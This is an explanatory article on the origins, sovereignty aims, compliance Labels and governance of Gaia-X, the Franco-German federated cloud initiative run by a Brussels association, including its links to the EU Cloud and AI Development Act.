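# Germany's Federal Economics Ministry and the founding of Gaia-X with France

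## What Germany proposed in 2019 and launched with France in 2020

Gaia-X is a European project for linking existing cloud and data services under common rules, so that customers can combine services from several providers and move between them. Germany's Federal Economics Ministry drew up the concept in 2019 with large German companies and research institutes. Peter Altmaier, then the minister, presented it at the government's Digital Summit in Dortmund that October. He and the French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, launched the project on 4 June 2020. A non-profit association in Brussels has run Gaia-X since 2021.

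### Cloud, federation and data spaces

A company that uses cloud computing rents storage, computing power or software over a network and pays for what it uses, instead of buying and running its own machines. The largest providers, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Leaving one is harder than signing up, because a customer's programs come to rely on features that only that provider offers, contracts may carry penalties, and moving a large amount of data is slow and expensive. The ministry called this lock-in and gave it as one of the main reasons for Gaia-X.

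BMWi's concept paper *Das Projekt GAIA-X* (2019) describes a manufacturer that wants data from its automation component, which is built into another firm's machine and used in a third firm's factory. For example, the supplier of an electric drive in a packaging machine might want the drive's operating data to spot wear early and build a better drive next time. If the factory kept its data with Microsoft and the supplier worked with Amazon, the two companies had two options in 2019. They could pay programmers to connect their systems, and repeat the work for the next supplier, or one of them could move to the other's cloud. Either way, the factory had little control over what happened to the data afterwards, and operating data can reveal a lot about how a factory produces.

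In a federated infrastructure, both companies keep their current cloud providers. Each provider publishes a description of its services in a standard format, including where it stores data. The supplier looks up the factory's data in a shared catalogue. Common software verifies each side's identity, and the data carry machine-readable conditions, such as a limit on how many times the supplier may read them or a ban on passing them on. The arrangement should still work if the factory later moves from Microsoft to OVHcloud, a French provider. A data space extends the same idea to many companies, such as a carmaker and all its suppliers, under one set of agreed rules. Tardieu and Otto (2021) explained in *Digital Sovereignty, European Strength and the Data and Cloud Economy* that a data space needs no central store or single database format. Hubert Tardieu, from the French IT company Atos, and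 Boris Otto, from Germany's Fraunhofer research society, had both helped to start Gaia-X.

### How the idea came about

The immediate cause was the carmakers' choice of cloud providers. Volkswagen had chosen Amazon's cloud for a platform that was to span its supply chains, and BMW had chosen Microsoft's. Both wanted their suppliers to put production data on these platforms, which the suppliers disliked, as Arnold (2019) reported in *Finally a cloud for Europe's industry!*. The data contained the suppliers' know-how, but they could hardly refuse customers of that size. One of their most vocal supporters was the industrialist Friedhelm Loh, whose group had pressed the case in talks with the ministry, according to Rittal's *The Friedhelm Loh Group is an industry partner to the Gaia-X programme* (2019). The group also had a commercial interest, as it had just developed a small data centre for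 factory floors. But Tardieu and Otto also traced the project to unease about the German car industry's move to American clouds.

They also worried that German industry was late in adopting the cloud and that the companies using it depended on foreign providers. By their figures, only 26 per cent of European companies and 20 per cent of German ones used the cloud, against more than 60 per cent in Scandinavia. American and Chinese companies accounted for more than 70 per cent of the supply.

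The political decision came in the summer of 2019. Science|Business' *New Franco-German cloud computing project to set standards* (2020) traced the idea to a July conversation between Altmaier and Chancellor Angela Merkel, with France joining in August. Altmaier and Le Maire had already signed a manifesto for a European industrial policy that February, and the ministry later presented the joint work on Gaia-X as following from it.

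### Dortmund, October 2019

The Digital Summit (Digital-Gipfel) took place on 28 and 29 October. On the first day, BMWi (2019) announced that Altmaier would present the concept on the second, and quoted the minister calling data "the most important raw material of the future". Altmaier gave a speech, but tripped on the steps while leaving the stage and went to hospital with a broken nose. Accounts differ on who then introduced Gaia-X in his place. Basic Thinking (2020), a German technology site, and Rittal, whose owner spoke at the event, both named the research minister, Anja Karliczek. The federal government named Thomas Jarzombek, the ministry's commissioner for the digital industry. The concept was Altmaier's, and the day's official statements went out in his name.

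Chancellor Merkel backed the project. According to an AFP report carried by Rappler, her main concern was that American companies handled most industrial and consumer data, which put Europe in a dependent position that was "not good in the long run". She believed Europe could develop and run its own data infrastructure.

The concept paper was more technical and much more modest than this. A group from the ministry's side and companies such as Bosch, SAP, Siemens and Deutsche Telekom had developed it on the initiative of Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of government, business and unions for digital manufacturing. They divided digital infrastructure into three layers: networks and hardware, data storage, and the services that process data. Gaia-X was to cover the second and third layers but not the first, which included cables, chips and servers.

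BMWi proposed a network of "nodes" within those layers. Any cloud provider, established or new, could become a node by adopting the common technical design. So could operators of edge computing, which processes data near its source, for instance beside a production line where a machine must react within milliseconds. Every node would publish a description of where it stores and processes data, its technology, computing power, price model and energy use. A central directory would help customers find a suitable service, and ready-made framework contracts would spare them from negotiating each deal from scratch. Some software components, such as those for identity and access rights, could be compulsory for all providers.

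Providers would have to commit to common rules, and an independent third party would in principle check that they complied. The ministry planned to build on existing security standards from Germany's federal cybersecurity office and on a design for controlled data exchange from the International Data Spaces Association, which had more than 100 partners. A new European organisation would be responsible for the common design, the standards and the certification criteria. The ministry suggested making it a European cooperative society and wanted it founded in spring 2020. A first technical test was to follow in the second quarter, and live operation with the first providers and users at the end of that year.

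### What France had agreed to

France committed to less than that week's headlines suggested, and it did not endorse the German design. *Press Release on Franco-German common work on a secure and trustworthy data infrastructure* (Lebreton, 2019) reproduces the joint statement, in which the two governments agreed to develop the project together and show results by spring 2020. They promised a workshop for companies by the end of November, two joint working groups (one on organisation and one on technology) before the end of the year, and an event in Brussels for the other member states early in 2020. The concept paper invited European partners, "especially from France", to think it through further over the following weeks.

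Le Maire already had similar plans under way. Earlier that month the French government had enlisted OVH (now OVHcloud) and the software maker Dassault Systèmes, Meyer (2019) reported in *Europe Is Starting to Declare Its Cloud Independence*. An earlier French effort had failed. In 2012 France had put a combined 200 million dollars into two cloud companies, Numergy and Cloudwatt, and the state held a third of each, but neither found enough customers. The telecoms company SFR absorbed Numergy in 2016, and Orange was about to shut Cloudwatt down. Meyer asked the German ministry how Gaia-X would avoid the same end, what it would cost and how the ministry would judge its success, but got no answer.

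German business associations liked the idea but attached conditions. Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, wanted the project to be European from the start, with competitive functions and costs, and thought the public sector would have to play a key role, according to Bitkom's *German Digital Summit paves the way for the platform economy* (2019). Oliver Grün, who spoke for small IT firms, asked in European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Germany’s Digital Summit 2019* (2019) for quick implementation, ideally by the end of 2020, and constant checks on whether customers were adopting the offer. The internet industry association, in eco's *GAIA-X* (2019), wanted a mix of providers that included hyperscalers. Microsoft asked to take part. The ministry replied that it would not exclude companies based outside Europe if they followed European rules on data protection and sovereignty,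 though nobody had yet written the sovereignty rules.

### The position paper of February 2020

The Franco-German position paper followed on 18 February 2020, though the employers' association MEDEF (2020) and its German counterpart, the industry federation BDI, date it to the 19th. By then the project had the support of both governments and of cloud providers and customers in the two countries. According to Telecompaper's *Germany, France sign common paper to support European cloud infrastructure Gaia-X* (2020), the aim was to build common European "data and AI ecosystems". "Data sovereignty by design" would guide software development, so control over who may use data would be part of a service from the outset. Work would begin in a few sectors, including mobility, finance, health, agriculture and manufacturing. The two sides also agreed to create business models for data sharing and to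 open the ecosystems to anyone, without discrimination.

The paper was joint, so each government's own aims have to be inferred from what its ministers said around that time. Altmaier's ministry was thinking of German manufacturing. It saw the country's strength in specialised industrial knowledge and expected the next platforms to connect businesses, provided companies trusted one another enough to share data. Small and medium-sized firms, many of them wary of the cloud, were to benefit most. The ministry also needed a partner, because a purely German scheme could not have become a European standard.

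Le Maire put more weight on protection from American law. The Cloud Act of 2018 lets US law enforcement demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad, which Le Maire called "totally unacceptable". In the joint statement of October, he had asked for "data warehouses" and data pooling alongside interoperability, which sounds closer to building something than the German text does. The two positions differed in emphasis, and the common paper could accommodate both, but it left open how far Gaia-X should go in limiting the involvement of American providers.

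### The shortage of data for AI

From the beginning, both governments linked Gaia-X to artificial intelligence as a way to supply it with data. In its concept, the ministry reasoned that factories produced enormous amounts of data, but that different machine makers held it in separate systems and companies were reluctant to share it. Someone had to pool the data so that AI developers could use it. Gaia-X was meant to make data and services available for AI while protecting the owners' rights and trade secrets.

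Le Maire likewise argued that European firms could develop better algorithms with a larger pool of data. Grün had been blunter at the previous year's summit, arguing that AI could not succeed across Germany without data pools that small firms could also use. The joint work was formally based on a Franco-German AI roadmap of 16 October 2019.

The concept's examples include AI for clinical trials, AI-assisted triage in emergency departments and a research cloud for cancer genomes. In the last two, much of the difficulty is that hospitals hold sensitive records which they cannot simply hand over. The concept also lists high-performance computing as a service, but the ministers' case for Gaia-X was about access to data. The ministry's first suggestions for funding came from AI programmes, and the French government pointed to two schemes of its own with a budget of 30 million euros.

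### The launch of 4 June 2020

Altmaier and Le Maire presented the results of their joint work on 4 June 2020, during the pandemic and later than the spring date they had set. Altmaier spoke at the ministry in Berlin and Le Maire by video from Paris. The programme, *GAIA-X* (2020), was subtitled "A Franco-German Pitch towards a European Data Infrastructure". After the ministers spoke, there was an afternoon of expert talks. Engineers demonstrated a Franco-German "sovereign cloud" from OVHcloud, and the Dresden company Cloud&Heat showed a secure AI application finding and using services across the federation.

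The ministers published the project's first architecture paper that day, as the International Data Spaces Association recorded in *GAIA‑X Enters the Next Phase* (2020). A BMWi status report had already described the users' side, with working groups in eight fields from energy to smart homes. The other announcement that day was that 22 German and French companies and organisations would found a non-profit association in Brussels.

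Altmaier called the project "nothing less than a European moonshot in digital policy". Le Maire argued that the crisis had made it urgent, because companies had switched to home working almost overnight and the large technology firms were the winners. "We are not China, we are not the United States," he said, according to an Associated Press report carried by NDTV. Altmaier added that anyone who wanted the Gaia-X label would have to meet several sets of rules, including rules on moving data between providers. Neither minister gave financial details.

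Later critics measured Gaia-X against its timetable. The concept of October 2019 had promised live operation by the end of 2020. At the launch the date was early 2021, but reports differed on what would be ready. Science|Business wrote that the system would start then, while the Associated Press wrote that the platform would be running "at least in prototype form". The ministry's own list of questions and answers, which stayed online under its later abbreviation, BMWK, mentions only prototypes of the first services by early 2021, a few months later than the date first promised for live operation.

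Some thought even that was too slow. René Buest, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out in the Reuters report in TechCentral that the leading providers had already moved quickly to build up the market. Bitkom (2020) called the founding of an organisation a milestone and urged it to bring its first offers to market as soon as possible.

### Neither a state cloud nor a European hyperscaler

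The new Gaia-X organisation would write specifications and rules and develop open-source software. It would operate central services only where the network could not function without them and no member could supply them. Neither government proposed to own or run a cloud, or to build up a European company to rival Amazon. Gaia-X "is not intended to compete against existing offerings (such as hyperscalers)", BMWK wrote, and the federal government gave the same assurance in *Common digital infrastructure for Europe*. The ministry described itself and its French partner as neutral mediators between companies that had not worked together before. The French state had played a very different role in Numergy and Cloudwatt, where it was a shareholder in companies that needed to win customers. The governments' limited role in Gaia-X and its aim of not competing with existing providers explain why Amazon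 and Google could take part in the technical working groups before the launch.

Much of the public understood Gaia-X as a plan to build a European cloud. TechCentral ran the Reuters story under a headline about a plan to "build continental cloud to take on US giants", although the article itself described Gaia-X as a referee of common rules and not a direct rival. The Associated Press wrote of a "European cloud computing platform". The German government contributed to this impression. The minister announced the project as a moonshot, and Bundesregierung's *Data sovereignty is paramount* (2019) put its account of Dortmund under the heading "A European cloud" and described Gaia-X as an alternative to American and Chinese providers. BDI's *GAIA-X* also uses the phrase "the European cloud project", though the federation's joint declaration with MEDEF had used the more accurate "meta-cloud".

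A single Basic Thinking article from autumn 2020 contained both readings. It said that Gaia-X was no competitor to the American clouds, and a few paragraphs later that users would have to wait until early 2021 to switch to it from an American provider. Gaia-X was never going to be a service that users could switch to. Customers would still sign contracts with providers such as OVHcloud, Deutsche Telekom or even Microsoft, and Gaia-X would supply the rules that let them compare providers and switch between them.

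## What the founders meant by sovereignty and how Gaia-X checks for it

The founders used the word sovereignty for three aims. They wanted companies to keep control of their data, so that the factory in the ministry's example could decide who reads its machine data and for what purpose. They wanted cloud customers to be free to change providers. And they wanted Europe to depend less on foreign companies and foreign law.

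A service can meet one of these aims and miss the others. A company may be able to move its programs easily from Amazon to Google, but both providers are American. A European provider with poor export tools might keep its customers out of reach of American law and still lock them in. A contract that forbids a supplier to pass on the factory's data does not protect the data if a foreign court orders the cloud provider to hand it over.

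The ministry rarely distinguished between the three. In its questions and answers, BMWK gave "data sovereignty" as the first reason for Gaia-X, but the text under that heading is about the market power of non-European providers and trade conflicts, and it ends with Europe's need to "establish and maintain digital sovereignty permanently". The closest the ministry came to a definition was a later promise of a system for handling data and applications that "ensures full control over these". It did not specify whether the factory, the cloud customer or Europe would have that control.

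*The Discursive Struggle for Digital Sovereignty* (Adler-Nissen and Eggeling, 2024) uses the Gaia-X debate as its case study and finds no single understanding of digital sovereignty in the EU. According to *Sending Signals or Building Bridges?* (Wenzelburger, 2024), most research distinguishes three sides of the term: control over infrastructure (the state), a strong domestic digital industry (business), and the protection of norms and values (individual rights). A customer's freedom to change provider does not fit neatly under any of these.

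### The founders' argument

The argument for Gaia-X was that data is becoming a key resource, and that Europeans lose control by relying on non-European companies to store and process it. Common rules and open interfaces, the argument went, can restore that control without a new European provider.

Altmaier's comparison of data to a raw material is a little misleading, because a supplier that has read a factory's data can keep a copy. Control therefore has to cover what the recipient does with the data afterwards, which is why the founders cared so much about conditions of use.

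The reliance on foreign providers is also well documented. *Bright or Cloudy?* (2020), an essay by Kaan Sahin for the German Council on Foreign Relations, put worldwide cloud revenue at 96 billion dollars in 2019, more than twice the figure for 2017. In the largest segment, ready-made software that customers use over the internet, Microsoft had 17 per cent of the market, Salesforce 12 and Adobe 10. SAP was the only European company Sahin named among the top five. Six years later, American firms still dominated almost every major layer of software, according to *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

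Reliance on a provider can reduce control in different ways. Lock-in is a common commercial problem that can occur with European providers too. Exposure to the US Cloud Act comes specifically from using American companies. Sahin wrote that the law "theoretically" compels them to give access and that legal experts were debating it. The ministry's reference to trade conflicts points to a third risk, that a government might use Europe's dependence as leverage. Better export tools would solve lock-in but not the other two problems.

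The last step is the weakest. Sahin observed that Gaia-X "skips the extreme difficulty" of building a European hyperscaler and planned to spend only tens of millions of euros, while American and Chinese companies were investing billions every year. Gaia-X meant to write rules, which costs far less than building data centres, so that comparison doesn't settle the matter. It is harder to answer Sahin's other doubt, that the technology was complex and both providers and customers would have to find it workable and worth the cost.

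Even so, Sahin supported Gaia-X in the essay. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had spoken of "mastery and ownership" of key technologies. Sahin thought the project represented another kind of sovereignty, based on rules and standards, and called it Europe's best chance of staying competitive in technology.

The founders replied that nobody needed a new giant, because Gaia-X would show small firms the alternatives and help European providers grow. This reply rests on an idea of sovereignty as choice. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* explains that complete self-sufficiency is neither possible nor sensible, and that having several alternatives may be enough. Some dependencies are unavoidable, such as Europe's need to import rare earths, but Europeans could in principle reduce American dominance of cloud computing, because it has grown up over the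 years.

This is a good answer for control over data and freedom to switch, since both depend largely on contracts, formats and interfaces. It is much less convincing on independence, because common rules can show a customer which services are beyond the reach of American law, but somebody still has to build those services and make them good enough to move to. The loose use of "sovereignty" hid this gap, so a critic who wanted independence and a supporter who wanted easier switching could appear to disagree about Gaia-X when both were right.

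### From a signed description to a Label

The Association, the Brussels non-profit that runs Gaia-X, turned these aims into criteria for individual services. It first published them in two documents, one on policy rules and Labels and one on the Trust Framework, and later replaced both with a single Compliance Document. Version 3.0.0, from May 2026, sets a minimum called Standard Compliance and three optional Labels above it (Gaia-X, 2026).

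Suppose a medium-sized company in Leipzig rents out online storage from its own data centre. It first has to prove its identity by submitting a registration number, such as its VAT number. A notary service looks the number up in an official database, which also returns the country of the head office. The company then signs terms that oblige it to keep its statements up to date. If the Association learns of a false statement that breaks the rules, it will mark the company's signing key as untrusted.

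Next, the company describes its storage service in a fixed vocabulary that software can read. The description covers the contract and its governing law, how to export data, what happens in case of bankruptcy, and any other services the storage depends on. The company adds a hash, a short code computed from the file, to each reference to an outside document so that anyone can later detect a change. It signs the whole description with an electronic certificate from a firm that has checked the company's identity.

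The signed description goes to a Digital Clearing House, an operator that runs the Association's checking software. The software checks the signature, the format, and whether the information required by each criterion is present. If everything is there, the Clearing House issues a signed credential for Standard Compliance. Customers can look it up at any time and see who vouched for each statement.

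Much of this depends on what the provider declares. The Association distinguishes validation, which checks that a statement is plausible, from verification, which checks against evidence that it is true. The software can look up some facts, such as the registration number, but it does not check the content of the linked documents, and the company remains responsible for their accuracy. Standard Compliance therefore shows a customer who made a promise and how it was worded, but not that anyone has tested it.

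For a Label, the company has to meet further criteria, and at the higher levels outside assessors come in. The main differences, as the Association sets them out, are these:

| What the provider must show | Standard Compliance | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security measures | Declaration | Declaration | Certification | Certification |
| Help with switching provider | Declaration | Declaration | Declaration | Certification |
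| Option of a contract under European law | No requirement | Declaration | Declaration | Declaration |
| Storage and processing in the EU/EEA | No requirement | No requirement | Available as an option, certification | Always, certification |
| Headquarters in the EU/EEA and no foreign control | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | Certification |

Level 1 adds requirements to those of Standard Compliance, but a company can still declare for itself that it meets them. The Leipzig company would have to follow EU data protection law and meet environmental targets. In a cool climate, for instance, its data centre may draw at most 1.3 units of energy for every unit that reaches the computers.

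At Level 2, auditors have to certify that the company meets twenty security criteria, from staff training to encryption. The company can reuse certificates it already holds, such as C5 from Germany's federal cybersecurity office or the international standard ISO 27001. It must also let customers choose to keep all their data in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

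Almost all the rules on Europe's independence are at Level 3. The provider must have its registered head office, headquarters and main establishment in the EU or EEA, and shareholders from outside may not control it, directly or indirectly. Non-European subcontractors must not have access to customer data or to the system that manages logins. The provider must also be able to keep the service running with its own skills or adequate alternatives.

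An exception weakens these requirements considerably. Where the Association lists fewer than two recognised standards for a criterion, a provider may use a declaration even if the level calls for certification. All twenty security criteria have at least two standards, so an auditor has to check them. The rule on keeping data in Europe also has two. But the criteria on headquarters and operating autonomy have only one, the French cybersecurity agency's SecNumCloud, and those on foreign control and the limits on subcontractors have none. In version 3.0.0 a provider can therefore declare for itself that it meets most of the criteria that set Level 3 apart, including the absence of foreign control. It can do the same for Level 3's two criteria on switching provider. Certification becomes mandatory for a criterion once the Association lists a second standard.

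The Association has also relaxed its rules for how providers submit certificates. For Levels 2 and 3, it had required an approved notary to convert each paper certificate into a signed, machine-readable one. According to Gaia-X's *Changelog* (2026), it suspended that requirement in May until at least three independent notaries are available. Version 3.1.0, published in July, does not list the headquarters rule among its updated criteria.

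The founders had more than storage in mind, and Gaia-X has separate criteria for control over shared data. A company that offers data to others must attach a machine-readable licence and have permission from whoever holds the rights. It may deliver the data only to recipients who meet the conditions and have accepted the contract. For example, a patient might release medical data only to non-profit laboratories in certain countries. Levels 2 and 3 require most of these points to be certified, but the Association describes the kind of assessment it wants without naming a standard that provides it. The criteria cover who receives data and on what terms. If a recipient then makes a forbidden copy, the data holder must rely on usage logs and the contract.

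### An American provider in Frankfurt and a European reseller

An American provider with data centres in Frankfurt could get a Level 2 Label. It would need security certificates, a contract option under European law and an option to keep data in Europe, and the large American companies should be able to meet all three requirements. It might also do as well as any European competitor on freedom to switch, since Level 2 only requires it to declare how customers can export their data and what leaving will cost.

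The result is mixed on control over data. An auditor has to certify that the provider submits government requests for data to legal review, tells the customer about them when the law permits, and limits what it hands over. These procedures regulate access under a law such as the Cloud Act but do not prevent it. The provider clearly fails on independence. Putting the Frankfurt data centres into a German subsidiary could meet the headquarters rule, but it would not get the provider to Level 3 because the American parent would still control the subsidiary.

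A European provider that resells American technology is a harder case, because "reselling" can mean two things. If the provider puts its own brand on storage that runs in Microsoft's cloud, it is unlikely to get beyond Level 2. A service built on other services gets the lowest level among them, which the Association calls the "weakest link". For a higher level, Microsoft would also have to have no access to the data or the login system. Customers would have a European contract partner and perhaps better support, but they would be no more independent than Microsoft's direct customers.

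The provider might instead license American software and run it in its own data centres with its own staff. It could then reach Level 3 if the American company had no access to data or logins and the service could continue after the two companies stopped working together. How long it could continue without updates is a difficult technical question, and under the exception described above the provider may answer it by declaration. This arrangement gives good control over data and good protection against foreign law. It gives less independence from foreign companies, since one still supplies the software, and customers may find it hard to leave if their own programs depend on that software. The Level 3 rules cover who owns and operates a service, and a provider can meet them with technology from any country.

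In a press release of 28 April 2026, Gaia-X (2026) counted over 600 cloud and edge services in the catalogue of CISPE, an association of European cloud infrastructure providers. Only 14 of them, or about 2 per cent, met Level 3. The number of providers may be smaller still, since one company can offer several services. The release gives no figures for customers or sales, and a catalogue entry doesn't show that anyone has bought the service. The low number could mean that few European providers qualify, or that qualifying providers see little reason to apply for a voluntary Label.

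### The Cloud and AI Development Act

Public buyers could soon be legally required to consider sovereignty. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, partly to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), member states would assess the risks to their sovereignty, and public authorities would buy cloud services under a common framework. Cloud services would fall into four "Union assurance levels". Providers would assess themselves or undergo an independent audit, and public buyers would have to require minimum levels, according to the legislative tracker BILL (2026).

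The method resembles that of the Gaia-X Labels, but the Commission is concerned mainly with Europe's independence and much less with a factory's control over its machine data. EPRS quotes a definition from the Commission's research centre that refers to the EU's own capacity for "strategic independence" while it stays open to global networks.

The proposal may also do less for independence than its supporters hope. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written for the organisation Open Future, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) argue that the Commission presents reliance on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but treats it as an information-security risk. They think the rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up an open-source, interoperable European alternative. Their criticism resembles the old objection to Gaia-X that classifying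 services does not create new ones. Public purchasing could at least bring European providers some business, which a voluntary Label cannot guarantee.

The Association welcomed the proposal in June as an important step for Europe's capacity, competitiveness and strategic autonomy. In its statement, published in Daily Squib's *Gaia-X Welcomes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), it also called for a "practical trusted path" to digital sovereignty. The Association has an interest in the outcome because it already has its own criteria, Labels and checking software. German industry also supported the proposal, though Bitkom asks in *Cloud AI Development Act* for verifiable criteria, levels that reflect the risk of each use, and openness to trusted partners. Most of the opposition has come from outside the EU, where critics consider the proposal discriminatory.

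The Act was still in the legislative process on 18 November 2026, when EPRS last updated its briefing. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, decide on it jointly. Members of Parliament want it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). One dispute is over whether the sovereignty requirements should also bind private operators of critical services. The telecoms association Connect Europe likes the general direction of Parliament's draft report but has urged caution on that point, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans*.

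## The Brussels association and the governments' place in it

A private association wrote the Labels and their exceptions. Its members draft the criteria, its board approves them, and no ministry has a seat on that board. The governments chose this arrangement, and critics soon argued that it gave large companies too much influence.

### Why the governments chose an association

The Association is an AISBL (*association internationale sans but lucratif*), the Belgian legal form for non-profit bodies with an international purpose. It has members instead of shareholders and may not pay them profits. Other organisations in the field are also AISBLs, including the Eclipse Foundation, which looks after open-source software projects.

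The ministry wanted companies that sell cloud services and companies that buy them to work out the rules together. It believed demand from users would decide whether Gaia-X succeeded, and business was to pay part of the cost. A neutral organisation was supposed to balance the different interests. It would be open to any company that shared the project's aims and followed the project's rules, and it would speak for its members abroad and work with existing standards bodies.

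The alternatives to an association had drawbacks. A German or French agency would have had little authority in the other country, and an EU agency would have needed European legislation. A state-owned company would have had to find customers, which Numergy and Cloudwatt had failed to do, and it would have competed with the providers whose cooperation Gaia-X needed. But in an association, ministers cannot order the members, who take part voluntarily, to keep to a timetable.

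### Three dates and 22 founders

Accounts of the founding give different dates because it took three steps. On 4 June 2020 the ministers presented the plan, and 22 companies and organisations announced that they would set up the Association. The 22 signed the founding documents in Brussels that September, as Deutsche Telekom (2020) announced on the 15th. But an AISBL does not legally exist until the Belgian state recognises it by royal decree, and the authorities still had to complete their checks. Leibiger's *T-Systems CTO Maximilian Ahrens elected GAIA-X Chairman* dates the legal founding to January 2021. Only then could the Association admit more members.

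The founders fall roughly into three groups:

| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of cloud, software or network services | Deutsche Telekom, SAP, PlusServer, German Edge Cloud, DE-CIX | OVH, Orange, Atos, Scaleway, 3DS Outscale, Docaposte |
| Users | BMW, Bosch, Siemens, Beckhoff Automation | EDF, Safran, Amadeus |
| Research and industry bodies | Fraunhofer, International Data Spaces Association | Institut Mines-Télécom, CISPE |

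The founders are usually counted as 11 from each country, which is correct only if CISPE, a European association based in Brussels, is counted as French. Providers and users are also hard to separate, since Siemens and Bosch also sell software. Still, about half of the founders were in the business that Gaia-X was going to write rules for. German Edge Cloud belonged to the group of Friedhelm Loh, who had pressed for the project in 2019. BMW joined too, although its choice of Microsoft's cloud had helped prompt the suppliers' complaints. A BMW manager listed "reducing dependencies" among the aims the company shared with Gaia-X.

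### Who decides

All members have a seat in the General Assembly, which elects the Board of Directors every two years and votes on financial matters. In the first large election, held electronically on 7 June 2021, the members chose 26 directors from 64 candidates. Maximilian Ahrens of T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT subsidiary, took over as chairman from Hubert Tardieu, who had supervised the founding.

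The board appoints the chief executive, who runs the daily business with a small management team. The board also approves the documents that define Gaia-X, such as the technical architecture and the Compliance Document, which sets the criteria for Labels. Gaia-X (2026) counted 65 board decisions in the year to June 2026. Committees of members do much of the drafting beforehand. One works on the technology, another turns principles such as transparency and data protection into rules, and a third collects information about the market.

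France and Germany still have the most weight. Of the 24 organisations that won board seats in 2025, eight were French and six German, according to the list in Gaia-X (2025). The other ten came from seven countries. The assembly also elected two independent directors, including Tardieu. Seven of the founders or their institutes were on the list, including OVHcloud, SAP and Siemens, but Deutsche Telekom, BMW and Bosch were not.

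The governments have their own body, the Governmental Advisory Board, where participating states discuss the Association's direction and the European Commission attends as an observer. Nine countries and the Commission took part in the meeting of 16 April 2026. The board can agree a common position, as it did unanimously that day, but the directors decide what to do with its advice.

Governments have more direct influence over the national hubs, which help companies in their country start projects and find partners. The hubs are not part of the Association. Europe had 19 of them by June 2021. In Austria, the research institute AIT runs the hub on behalf of the innovation ministry and the state secretariat for digitalisation, according to APA-OTS's *AIT treibt Aufbau zukunftsfähiger und souveräner Datenräume voran* (2026). The hub offers free online training and advises politicians as well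 as companies. An AIT manager also sits on the Association's board, as does the president of the Spanish hub. National programmes are therefore represented on the board, but these two directors speak for their institutes and cannot bind a government.

The ministries therefore kept the right to advise and the power to spend their own money. They could fund projects that used Gaia-X, as Germany did, and attach conditions to the grants. They could also write Gaia-X's rules into law or public contracts. But they could not dismiss a chief executive or block a weak criterion.

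### Who pays

The Association gets most of its funding from its members' annual fees. It has more than 250 members from industry, research and public institutions, according to FINEENG's *INTERVIEW WITH GAIA-X*. It also takes part in EU-funded projects, starting with a support centre for data spaces in 2022. In the year to June 2026, the board approved contributions to several more, including a successor to that centre and a project on digital product passports, which record a product's materials and history.

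Because it charges fees, the Association depends less on any one government's budget and more on companies that consider membership worth paying for. The board set up a working group on membership growth in 2024–25. In its report to the 2026 assembly, management promoted membership by saying that it "determines whether you consume trust or shape it." This might worry a small cloud provider, because a large competitor can afford to send more people to the committees.

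### The dispute over non-European members

The founders invited non-European companies from the start, provided they shared "European standards and values". Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined, as did the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba. They could work in the committees, but under the Association's articles, members from outside the EU cannot sit on the Board of Directors.

In 2025 the Association created a General Advisory Board for these members, which makes non-binding recommendations and helps adapt the Gaia-X rules to the law of other countries. It first covered Japan, South Korea, Canada, Switzerland and Norway. Norway's inclusion suggests that the dividing line is EU membership. If so, a Norwegian provider could qualify for the strictest Label but not for a seat on the board that approves the Label's criteria. The General Advisory Board did not initially cover the United States,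 although the largest foreign members are American.

This compromise did not satisfy some advocates of open-source software. In November 2020, two of them, Stefane Fermigier and Sven Franck, warned in a Euractiv article that Gaia-X could be a "trojan horse for Big Tech". They compared it with Andromeda, the French programme behind Numergy and Cloudwatt, and argued that public money in that programme had ended up benefiting large non-European companies.

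The comparison is only partly convincing. Unlike Andromeda, the Association does not put public money into cloud providers, so any capture would have to come through the rules. Companies that would benefit from mild rules could help write them, and customers might then mistake a Gaia-X certificate on an American service for a guarantee of independence.

American companies could also have influence indirectly. Amazon's cloud division belonged to CISPE, one of the 22 founders. Two of the directors elected in 2025 came from the industry associations Bitkom and DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include large American technology companies. A director from such an association does not necessarily take the American side, but a ban on foreign directors cannot by itself rule out American influence.

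The rules are the best evidence on whether the American members captured the association, and that evidence is mixed. Level 3's ban on foreign control is hard to explain if those members had taken over the drafting. But providers themselves declare that they comply with the ban, and the lower levels are open to American companies, so the outcome could be quite acceptable to a hyperscaler.

### Infighting and Scaleway's exit

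In October 2021, Clothilde Goujard and Laurens Cerulus reported in Politico, under a headline that included the phrase "chaos and infighting", that disputes among corporate members were delaying Gaia-X. They also reported that participants from both companies and governments were disappointed.

The Association's own dates confirm the delay, though not its cause. The ministry had expected prototypes of the first services by early 2021. In June of that year, Leibiger gave the end of 2021 as the date for the first services. When Francesco Bonfiglio, the Association's first chief executive, left in 2023, he announced that Gaia-X would "finally" become tangible at the end of that year, with compliance services and a first public catalogue. CISPE had demonstrated a catalogue of 176 services in November 2022, more than a year and a half after the first prototypes were expected.

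Quarrels between competitors are probably not the whole explanation. *Das Projekt Gaia-X* (Person, Schütrumpf and Möslein, 2022), a handbook from the German research centre ZEVEDI, reports that more than 2,500 participants from hundreds of companies and other organisations were involved by January 2022. They were supposed to find solutions that everyone could accept. A carmaker, a hospital and three rival cloud providers would need a long time to agree on a common format even if they got on well.

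Scaleway, one of the French founders, announced in November 2021 that it was leaving Gaia-X. Its chief executive, Yann Lechelle, complained that the project had been sidetracked and was reinforcing an already uneven market. The exit was damaging because Scaleway was the kind of European provider that Gaia-X was meant to help. But its larger French competitor OVHcloud stayed, won a board seat and was among the first five providers with a Level 3 service, so European providers disagreed on whether membership was worthwhile.

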